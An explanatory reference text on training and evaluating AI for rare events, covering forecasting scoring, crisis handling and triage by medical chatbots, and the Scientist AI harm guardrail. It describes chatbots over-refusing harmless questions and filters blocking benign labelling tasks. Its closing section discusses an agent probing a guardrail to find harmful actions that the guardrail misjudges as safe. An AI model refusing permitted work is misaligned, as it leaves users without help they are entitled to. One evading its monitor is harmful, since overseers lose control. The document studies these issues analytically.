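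A detail of the training method can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding accurate probabilities. A common method called GRPO samples several answers to the same question and rewards each one by how far its score exceeds the group's average. The standard version then divides this difference by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and the group has two answers, 0.5% and 1.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the lower answer has the better Brier score by 0.0002. If it does, the higher answer is better by 0.0198, or 99 times as much. Since "no" is 99 times as likely as "yes", the two effects cancel out on average without the division, and the model stays near 1%. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so the frequent "no" outcomes dominate and push the model toward zero.

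Ye and colleagues prove that the division generally shifts the probabilities a model learns to report. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was correct. They leave the division out, as do Mantic, Chandak and both of Turtel's projects.

Yes/no scoring can also hide errors about how bad an event will be. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 12 weeks of 1,339 local measles seasons from 1928 to 1962 and asked for a range of later case numbers. More capable models gave better ranges two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead, because they extended the early growth and set the upper end too high. This error didn't show up when the researchers scored only whether cases would pass a threshold. A developer who removes numerical questions from training loses the chance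 to correct it.

### Why rare events teach so little

Suppose a training set has 200 questions about unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening before its deadline. On average two will happen, and there is a 13% chance that none will. If none does, a model that answers 0% every time gets the best score, whichever scoring rule the developer uses. If the disasters are related, one pandemic could make 50 questions resolve "yes", and the model would instead learn to overestimate the probability of pandemics.

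Asking about the same event on several dates doesn't help much with this. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks and got better forecasts than with one date per event, but each event still had only one outcome.

Checking calibration on rare events is just as hard. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event occur, a developer needs about 300 questions with a true probability of 1%, or about 30,000 with a true probability of 0.01%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models fairly well calibrated on events with less than a 10% chance and overconfident about likely ones. That is encouraging for forecasts around 8%, but a test that groups everything below 10% can't show whether a 0.1% forecast should have been 1%.

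Generated questions also concern much more likely events than disasters. The outcome was "yes" for 29% of the questions by Bosse and colleagues and 27% of the training questions in Turtel's comparison of scoring rules. The share was 22% for the 300 Polymarket questions in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports shares of 14% and 11% in two samples of ForecastBench market questions. Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard questions to which a simple forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few such questions.

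A model can absorb the frequency of "yes" in its training and use it as a starting point. If that frequency is 27% but only 1% of an emergency agency's questions come true, the model's answers will be too high. If the questions are otherwise similar, the correction is to multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.27/0.73}\approx 0.027,$$

which turns an answer of 10% into one of about 0.3%. This is a form of importance weighting, and it requires an estimate of how often the agency's events happen, which is exactly what is hard to know for rare ones.

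Mistakes in recording outcomes set another limit. When a human expert checked 100 of the questions by Bosse and colleagues, one recorded as "yes" should have been "no". If 1% of all "no" outcomes are mislabeled, an event with a true probability of 0.1% will appear to happen 1.1% of the time, and a model that learns from those labels will overestimate the risk elevenfold. Paleka and colleagues note that earlier work found errors in 1% to 5% of automatically resolved questions. They also show that, with such errors, a model can get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by stating the true ones. Developers who want accurate forecasts below 1% therefore need to check "yes" outcomes much more carefully, which is feasible because there are few of them.

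### History, conditions and consistency

Historical records contain many more rare events than the last two years of news. Merrill and colleagues used records of COVID-19 in 60 countries, 12 episodes of hyperinflation, the American housing bubble and measles. A developer can use the frequency of such events as a starting point, or train on the records directly.

Language models have already read about famous disasters, so a historical question may only test their memory. Merrill and colleagues avoided this by showing the models unlabeled numbers, but a model can't then apply what it knows about epidemics or currencies. Telling the models that the measles numbers described a contagious disease removed most of the more capable models' disadvantage at 20 weeks. Such context didn't help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still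 followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

Conditional questions break a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a new flu strain might have a 20% chance of spreading among farm animals, a 5% chance of then passing between people and a 10% chance of then escaping containment, which together make a 0.1% chance. Bosse and colleagues call conditional questions perhaps the most promising extension of their work and especially valuable for policy decisions.

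But a conditional question gets an answer only if its condition comes true. In the flu example, the question about containment would have an outcome in only 1% of cases, so the developer would still need past outbreaks to learn from. Errors also multiply, so a model that overestimates the probability of each of the three steps by half will give a final answer 3.4 times too high. When the condition is a decision, such as stockpiling vaccines, the countries that make it may be the ones that expect an outbreak, and a model trained on their outcomes could predict that stockpiles make pandemics more likely.

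Consistency checks don't need an outcome, so developers can apply them to questions about 2035. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a war by June can't be more likely than a war by December. Such checks can also connect rare events with less rare ones. A model that gives a disaster a 0.1% chance in each of the next 12 months and a 5% chance over the whole year is inconsistent, because the chance over the year can't exceed the sum of the monthly chances, which is 1.2%.

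Chandak and colleagues tested their model with ten existing consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, without training it on the checks. Their main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, but their detailed results show only 15% and 4%. The model got better at giving a consequence at least as high a probability as its cause, but worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up. Training directly on the checks might do more, but a model can pass nearly all of them by giving every disaster the same tiny probability. A developer would need to set at least some of the probabilities using another source, such as the historical frequency of floods or epidemics.

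## Questions written for rare emergencies: mental health and medical advice

Forecasting models learn little about disasters because disasters are rare. Chatbots have a related problem with personal emergencies. Some users are in crisis at any given moment, but crisis messages make up such a small share of the total that a random sample of the logs contains very few. Developers who want to train on crisis messages have to search for them or write them.

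OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how small the share is. The last two columns of the table show what a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain at those rates.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected in 10,000 messages | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1 | 37% |
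| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.7% |
| Unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3 | 5% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. The rows overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign. Still, 0.07% and 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users are 70,000 and 150,000 people, and ChatGPT has several hundred million weekly users.

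If training messages were sampled in the same proportions as deployed use, a set of 100,000 would contain about ten with signs of psychosis or mania and 50 with signs of suicidal thinking. Requiring each group to make up at least 1% of the set would raise both to 1,000, which is 100 times as many of the first and 20 times as many of the second. OpenAI doesn't give the share it used in training.

### Definitions, clinicians and difficult tests

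OpenAI first identified the kinds of harm that could occur and measured them with tests, user research and real conversations. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then trained the model, changed the product and measured again. It developed the definitions into what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad answers. In one example, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's answer takes the fear seriously but tells the user this isn't happening.

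More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, much as contractors had written answers for InstructGPT, and others rated the answers of different models. For testing, OpenAI put together more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas, choosing ones that were likely to produce bad answers. It compared the version of GPT-5 from August 2025 with the one it released in October:

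| Area | August score on the test | October score on the test | Fall in bad answers on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, one of the older models.

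The rise from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed independently on 5% of conversations, the first would score 0% and the second about 95% on a test made only of the first model's failures. Scores on two older sets of self-harm questions rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%.

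The estimates for real use are better evidence because they come from actual conversations. They also include the effects of product changes, such as sending sensitive conversations to a safer model. But OpenAI uses its own system to find the conversations and its own taxonomies to define a bad answer, and it reports only the relative change. A 65% fall could mean that bad answers to suicidal messages went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. In a million messages, about 500 of them suicidal, bad answers would fall from 100 to 35 in the first case and from ten to three or four in the second.

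Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if good and bad answers were equally common. A 92% score from an automated grader therefore mainly measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's definitions, which some clinicians would dispute. None of these figures measure whether the people in these conversations got help.

The update may have made the model slightly less accurate on factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and false ones rose from 49% to 52%. Chance typically moves such a comparison by about one point, so the rise in false answers is probably real. Interference from the new training may have caused it, but OpenAI may have changed other things in the same update.

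### What physicians put into HealthBench

OpenAI had already used physicians to write a broader medical test, HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, which cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear communication. The 262 physicians who wrote the criteria had practiced in 60 countries and 26 specialties.

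Physicians also listed the types of situation to include, but a language model wrote most of the conversations. The rest came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a collection of health questions that people often search for on Google. Most HealthBench questions are therefore part scenario-written and part synthetic, because experts chose the subject and the standard for a good answer and a model wrote the text.

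Physicians chose the situations in HealthBench, but few of them were psychiatric emergencies. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a model to sort 18,707 consumer questions from six publicly available health tests. Only 73 concerned suicidal thoughts. Of those, 62 were posts from a medical forum and at most nine came from HealthBench. A model that mishandles one suicidal conversation in five would still have a 13% chance of getting all nine right.

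Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, also compared the questions in the six tests with the reasons Americans visit doctors' offices. Managing chronic disease was the main reason for 39% of visits but the subject of only 5.5% of the questions. The questions could still be realistic, because people may ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't book an appointment for. The study didn't test whether models do worse on the neglected subjects, but it does show that a high average on these tests is very weak evidence of how well a model would respond to a suicidal user.

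### An independent test of medical urgency

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how soon to see a doctor. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within weeks. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical cases, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with findings such as lab results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided the right level of urgency. For 30 of the 60 versions, only one level was acceptable:

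| Right advice | Case versions | Correct answers | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | – |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | – |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64). Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very serious cases may be too rare in the training data. A reviewer had proposed this explanation, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The study doesn't test it, and it fits the results only partly. Sore throats and other minor complaints are surely common in questions to chatbots, yet the model did worst on cases like these. It also made no mistakes in 128 further answers about emergencies such as stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and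 a torn aorta. Medical texts describe these at length, so a subject can be rare in chat logs and still be familiar to the model. In the emergencies it missed, the danger depended on how the illness would develop.

The 64 emergency answers also contain less information than their number implies. They come from two illnesses, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in two versions. The model underestimated the two asthma versions 15 and 13 times out of 16, and the two diabetes versions 5 times and never. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard formula for the effective size of such a sample,

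$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where m is the number of answers per case and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. The counts imply that ρ is about 0.6, so with n = 64 and m = 16, the 64 answers are worth about six independent ones. They are good evidence that the model underestimates this kind of asthma attack but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

The form of the question also matters. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health made it choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same 60 case versions to six leading models in four ways. They didn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

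| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underestimated | Accuracy on all 60 case versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| As a patient might write | One letter | 21% | 84.4% |

For the free-text answers, two language models decided which of the four levels the advice matched. When they marked an emergency as underestimated, the advice was always to see a doctor soon. Typically, it was to see one that day and go to the emergency department if a home test result or symptom got worse. Across all cases, 60% of free-text answers depended on such information. A physician who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed.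 GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely.

According to DHInsights, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that people are meant to exchange several messages with ChatGPT Health. The Mount Sinai researchers replied that real patients give less complete information, which should make the task harder. Neither side has tested its claim. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model can ask questions and a prepared script supplies the patient's answers.

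Another result, whether a banner offering help appeared, doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the advice. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal lab results. Ten of the 14 versions of suicidal cases never triggered it, and it appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for those who had one. Perhaps the banner's developers had few examples of suicidal messages alongside blood tests, though the exam-like format may also have contributed.

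A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't reveal when it has underestimated an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its advice. The chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time. They gave the same rating to 95.6% of all their answers, so it carried almost no information.

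### Written emergencies and real ones

The patients in Ramaswamy and colleagues' questions report exact temperatures and lab values in tidy paragraphs, as few frightened people do. Researchers can measure how much written questions differ from real ones, at least for ordinary use. In the red-team paper's comparison, prompts within the two standard test sets were over three times as similar to each other as to real queries.

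If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%. The result sets no limit on the rate in real use unless the developer has a reason to think that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Test prompts about crises are supposed to differ from ordinary queries, so a fair comparison needs real messages from people in crisis, which companies rarely share.

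*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares written tests of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, with the company's own logs. Several of the researchers work there. They first ran Ash and six general models on four published sets of questions. On two sets, all the models scored close to 100%, so the questions no longer separated good models from bad. On another, the share of potentially harmful answers ranged from 6% for Ash to 52% for the worst model. A developer could therefore call the same model safe or unsafe depending on who wrote the questions.

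Real users were less direct than the test writers. One had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in this code, the risk-scanning software missed it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. A test writer would be unlikely to think of such a code, and searching the logs for words about suicide wouldn't find it.

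Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A language model flagged 800, and clinicians reviewed the 344 that the scanning software had missed. They confirmed 80 as involving suicide or self-harm, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all but three. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six involving risk. Ash had provided resources in all six. The researchers conclude that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations involve risk and receive no crisis resources. But a user at risk cares about the failure rate among risky conversations, and no failures in six is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

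### Too many emergencies

Training on more emergencies than people report can make a model see emergencies everywhere. If a model learns how common suicidal messages are from its training, raising their share from 0.05% to 5% multiplies the odds it gives to suicidal intent by

$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.0005/0.9995}\approx 105.$$

If one in 500 people who write "I'm so done with today" is suicidal, the model would put the chance at about one in six, and might respond to a complaint about work with a crisis hotline. A developer can reduce this problem by adding harmless messages that resemble the dangerous ones to the training data, so that the model learns how rarely those words signal a crisis.

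Stamatis and colleagues' first set of questions shows how cautious a specialized model can be. It contains 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk, from general statistics to requests that could help someone die. The table gives the share of runs in which the models answered directly:

| Risk of the question | Ash | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 100% |
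| Low | 27% | 89–93% |
| Medium | 18% | 62–69% |
| High | 0% | 34–79% |
| Very high | 0% | 0–14% |

Ash was safer on the dangerous questions but nearly useless on the harmless ones. If a user asks how many Americans die by suicide each year, the reply might be the number or a question about what prompted the user to ask. The second reply could suit a therapy app but would frustrate a student writing an essay. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's reluctance to answer could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mix of training questions, because Ash differs from the GPT models in many other ways.

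Caution can spread beyond the subject that prompted it. Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which safety training made models refuse obscure but harmless questions. Content filters caused a similar problem when Rajkomar and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 only to label HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The filters blocked 33, including some that were just short descriptions of symptoms.

A needless referral can also hurt someone who does need help. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals in mental health chats, one user said a crisis line had checked their location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. Clinicians in the study acknowledged that a referral can feel like abandonment, but still considered crisis support from a chatbot the greater risk. Healthy users object as well. In September 2025, after strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the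 head of ChatGPT, explained why the product was moving emotional messages to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Software that detects crises produces false alarms for a separate reason, which is that almost all messages are harmless. If a detector catches a share s of risky messages and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\lambda_k s}{\lambda_k s+(1-\lambda_k)f},$$

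where $\lambda_k$ is the share of messages that are risky. In the 600 random conversations, the language model that flagged risk caught all six risky ones and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, or 0.84%. Applied to a million messages at different rates of risk, such a detector would do as follows:

| Share of risky messages | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in Ash's conversations) | 10,000 | 8,333 | 55% |
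| 0.05% (suicidal thinking on ChatGPT) | 500 | 8,413 | 5.6% |
| 0.01% (psychosis or mania on ChatGPT) | 100 | 8,417 | 1.2% |

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) makes the same kind of projection for three existing filters. OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false positives in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The problem also affects OpenAI's own estimates. If its detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, OpenAI would measure psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages even if there were none, the same as its published figure.

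An inaccurate detector is still useful for collecting training questions. Clinicians who read 1,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT messages would have only a 39% chance of finding even one suicidal message. If they read 1,000 messages flagged by this detector, they would find about 56. All of these would be real users' messages, and the false alarms would supply harmless messages that resemble the suicidal ones. But the flagged messages would include only the kinds of crisis message that the detector recognizes, so clinicians would still have to write or search for the indirect ones.

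The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Ash's software shows a banner with crisis resources while the conversation continues, so a false alarm only briefly distracts the user. Refusing to answer or switching the user to another model does more harm when the alarm is false, so it needs stronger evidence of danger.

### Changes since 2025

OpenAI's more recent work concerns danger that can't be recognized from a single message. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations that contained serious warning signs. ChatGPT uses these notes for a limited time if a later conversation raises a related concern, so a request that looks harmless on its own may get a more careful answer. The question now includes things the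 user wrote on another day. A scenario writer therefore has to invent a history as well as a message, and a random sample of single messages can't contain such cases.

OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations simulating high risk improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, it reports gains of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI again designed the tests and left out the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. This time it also checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

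Independent tests of newer models have given better results on medical urgency, though on different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of 150 answers and overestimated it in 5.3%. It underestimated the urgency in 4 of its 50 answers to high-risk questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With only 50 such answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of underestimating urgency in high-risk cases like these could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

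## Questions about harm in the Scientist AI proposal

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner depended on software that judged whether a patient's message was dangerous. The Scientist AI proposal would extend this kind of check to every answer an AI system gives. Before releasing an answer, software would ask a question-answering predictor how much harm releasing it could do. Many of the predictor's questions would therefore come from a program.

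The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues set out the theory in the 2026 paper that defines a query as a context x and a statement y. They worry that current chatbots acquire goals nobody chose, partly by imitating people and partly because training rewards answers that please users. They propose instead a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

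The predictor would learn from much the same text as other models, but software would label the text first. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would be labeled as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a claim, with its source and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The predictor would also learn to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Because facts and claims have different formats, a user can ask whether something is true instead of asking what a person would say about it.

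The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and the data:

$$P(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D).$$

Here D is the dataset and $P_0$ is the prior, which assigns probabilities before any data and favors simple explanations. Every query then has one ideal answer, though that answer can be wrong about the world if the data are poor. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for open-ended questions, so the predictor Q approximates it.

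### The guardrail's questions

The guardrail is the part of the system that decides whether to release an answer. The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as severe mental-health harm to a certain number of initially healthy users. For each candidate answer, the software asks the predictor how likely H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. The guardrail then compares the two probabilities:

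$$\Delta=\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})\bigr),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The context c can include earlier exchanges. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system gives no answer.

Suppose the designers want to withhold any answer that at least doubles the odds of H, so α = ln 2, or about 0.69. If H has a probability of 0.1% without the answer and 0.5% with it, Δ is about 1.61 and the system withholds the answer. If the predictor wrongly gives 0.15% instead of 0.5%, Δ is about 0.41 and the system releases it. The guardrail therefore depends on small differences between small probabilities, which predictors learn poorly from training on forecasting questions.

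A predictor that has learned nothing about the effects of releasing answers will probably give both questions the same probability, so Δ will be zero and the system will release everything. Bengio and colleagues describe starting the predictor with answers near 50% as conservative. That would be true of a guardrail that blocks anything with a high probability of harm, like the one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024). But the 2026 rule compares two probabilities, and two answers of 50% give a Δ of zero, so a guardrail with too little training on harm questions would tend to approve answers.

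The comparison also treats not answering as the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis. Suppose someone who has overdosed asks whether they need an ambulance, and they have a 5% chance of dying if they get no answer. A vague answer that leaves the chance at 5% passes the check, even if a clear answer would have cut it to 1%.

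Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of H by just under 0.1 and the increases add, all of them pass a threshold of 0.1, but together they raise the probability of H from 0.1% to about 96%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also limit the risk from the whole series of answers. They say designers still have to establish how the risks of single answers combine.

### Where the two distributions enter

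Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of overconfidence failures among queries drawn from the deployment distribution λ falls to zero as training continues. For a chosen level ρ, a query counts as a failure if the predictor is much more confident than the posterior warrants. With ρ = 1%, this happens when the predictor gives a probability below 0.5% and the posterior is above 1%, or when it gives a probability above 99.5% and the posterior is below 99%.

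The proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption that errors of any fixed size become rare under λ with enough training. A failure at this level requires an error of more than half a percentage point, so the assumption covers it. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much training is enough. They compare the overconfidence that may remain on rare queries to established scientific theories that fail under conditions nobody had tested, and they suggest extra caution in safety-critical uses.

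The guardrail also changes λ. For each user question, the predictor gives one answer and then estimates harm twice, so two thirds of its queries are about harm, or more if designers check for several harmful events. When the predictor monitors another company's AI agent, nearly all its queries are about harm, because it only checks the agent's work.

Software writes these questions from a template, so the developer knows their wording before release. This avoids one of the main problems with the university chatbot, whose generated questions looked nothing like what students typed. The developer still doesn't know what the questions will contain, because users and agents supply the context and the candidate answer. A developer can generate training questions by inserting invented contexts into the template, but has to guess which contexts will occur.

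The training distribution π enters through a separate requirement. Bengio and colleagues require a set of safety-relevant queries S to receive at least a share $\tau_s$ of training:

$$\pi(S)\ge\tau_s>0.$$

This requirement sets a floor on coverage, but the paper gives no value for $\tau_s$. The set S includes the guardrail's own harm questions and every other query whose answer could change the probability of H. If H is a broad event, such as harm to users' mental health, S could include a large part of ordinary conversation. A developer might then meet the requirement with everyday questions and leave very few of the guardrail's own questions in training.

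Most of the guardrail's questions will also be about harmless answers. If one candidate answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a million checks will include only about 100 dangerous answers. A floor on harm questions in general could leave dangerous cases almost as rare as before, so a developer also needs a floor for contexts where harm is plausible.

### What the training share changes

With unlimited training, π hardly matters, because every π that gives some training to each kind of question has the same ideal predictor. The loss on each kind is zero if the predictor matches the posterior on it and positive otherwise, so the average loss is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every kind.

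In the Scientist AI design, the ideal probability of harm depends on the dataset and the prior, and asking about harm more often doesn't change it. Designers can therefore raise the share of dangerous contexts in the training questions without making the ideal predictor overestimate danger. This is an advantage over training a chatbot on extra crisis messages, which can teach it that crises are common.

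They have to raise the share of the question, though, and not the weight of one of its outcomes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue that a classifier that gives one class double weight has a preference. The mathematics supports the distinction. If harm has probability p and training counts harmful outcomes twice, the prediction q with the lowest expected log loss minimizes

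$$-2p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

If bad outcomes get double weight in training, the predictor's best answer is about 2% when the true risk is 1%, and 67% when the true risk is 50%. If the whole question gets double weight, both outcomes count twice as much and the best answer is still the true probability. Training can therefore give more weight to high-stakes questions without distorting the predicted probabilities, but giving more weight to bad outcomes exaggerates the risk.

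With limited training, π determines where errors remain. The following illustration, like the two bounds further on, is this reference's own. Suppose the developer can afford a million training questions, the loss on each kind of question is 100 divided by its number of examples, and nothing carries over between kinds:

| Share of training on harm questions | Loss on harm questions | Loss on other questions | Average loss in training |
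|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the loss on harm questions falls by a factor of 500 from the first row to the last. A developer who looked only at the average would have no reason to prefer any of these predictors. Real predictors share knowledge between kinds of question, which would probably shrink the differences.

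Harm questions, unlike forecasting questions, also don't need a known outcome. The training target is the posterior, which is defined for events in 2035 as well as for events last week, so the filters that removed long-term questions from forecasting sets don't apply. But the developer has to find a training signal that moves the predictor toward a posterior nobody can compute, and the paper doesn't specify the exact loss.

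The paper splits the loss into a part for explaining the data and a part for predicting future consequences, and stops the second part from changing the beliefs learned in the first. This keeps a predictor from adopting a view of the past because of its effects on the future, but it also means that harm questions only teach the predictor to work out consequences from what it already believes. If it has learned too little about how drugs interact, the developer has to add questions about pharmacology, because more questions about the harm of releasing dosage advice won't fill that gap.

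### Two bounds

The paper's definitions imply a limit on how bad the answers to harm questions can be. Suppose the average training loss is ε, and harm questions make up at least $\tau_s$ of training with an average loss of $\ell_S$. All losses are zero or more, so the harm questions can't contribute more than the total:

$$\tau_s\,\ell_S\le\pi(S)\,\ell_S\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell_S\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau_s}.$$

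If at least 1% of training questions are about harm and the average loss over all training questions is 0.001, the average loss on the harm questions is at most 0.1. Without a minimum share of harm questions, a low average loss doesn't limit the loss on them.

A loss of 0.1 is a weak guarantee for a guardrail. In the earlier example, the predictor said 0.15% when the right answer was 0.5%, and the system released a dangerous answer. That mistake adds only about 0.0025 to the log-score loss, so the predictor could make it on every harm question and its loss would still be one-fortieth of the limit. To guarantee a mistake this large on at most one harm question in 100, a developer with a 1% floor would need an average loss of about 0.00000025. With half of training on harm questions, 0.000013 would be enough. These figures are for the worst case, since the bound allows all the errors to fall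 on harm questions. In the table, the loss with a 1% share was half of what the bound permits.

The bound also applies to the harm questions as a group, not to each kind of harm. If questions about poisoning are 1% of the harm questions, they are 0.01% of all training questions, and the bound for them is 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10, which guarantees very little. Each kind of harm that matters needs its own floor. The developer also needs to know ε, the average distance from the posterior, which can't be computed for open-ended questions. In a simulated world where the posterior is known, a developer could measure ε.

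A second bound connects training to use. If no question is more than C times as common under λ as under π, then for any set of failures F,

$$\lambda(F)=\sum_{k\in F}\lambda_k\le\sum_{k\in F}C\,\pi_k=C\,\pi(F).$$

With C = 100, a failure rate of 0.01% in training can become 1% in use. A factor this large is plausible here. If harm questions make up two thirds of the predictor's queries but only 1% of its training questions, they are about 67 times as common in use as in training. Making them half of the training questions would lower this ratio to 1.33. But the condition has to hold for each individual question, so C is infinite if any question occurs in use but never in training.

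The second bound is least useful when someone is trying to get past the guardrail. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that also covers AI risk, Bengio warned that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could search for actions that the guardrail wrongly judges safe, as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. The agent then controls λ and can concentrate its requests on the guardrail's mistakes, however rare they are in training. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 different harmful proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

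Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject a question when the answer is unreliable. This helps if the estimates are accurate on the questions the predictor answers badly. But the most dangerous queries are those on which it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and the same lack of training could make its reliability estimate wrong too. The 2026 paper excludes adversarial queries from its argument.

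### Single mistakes and coordinated ones

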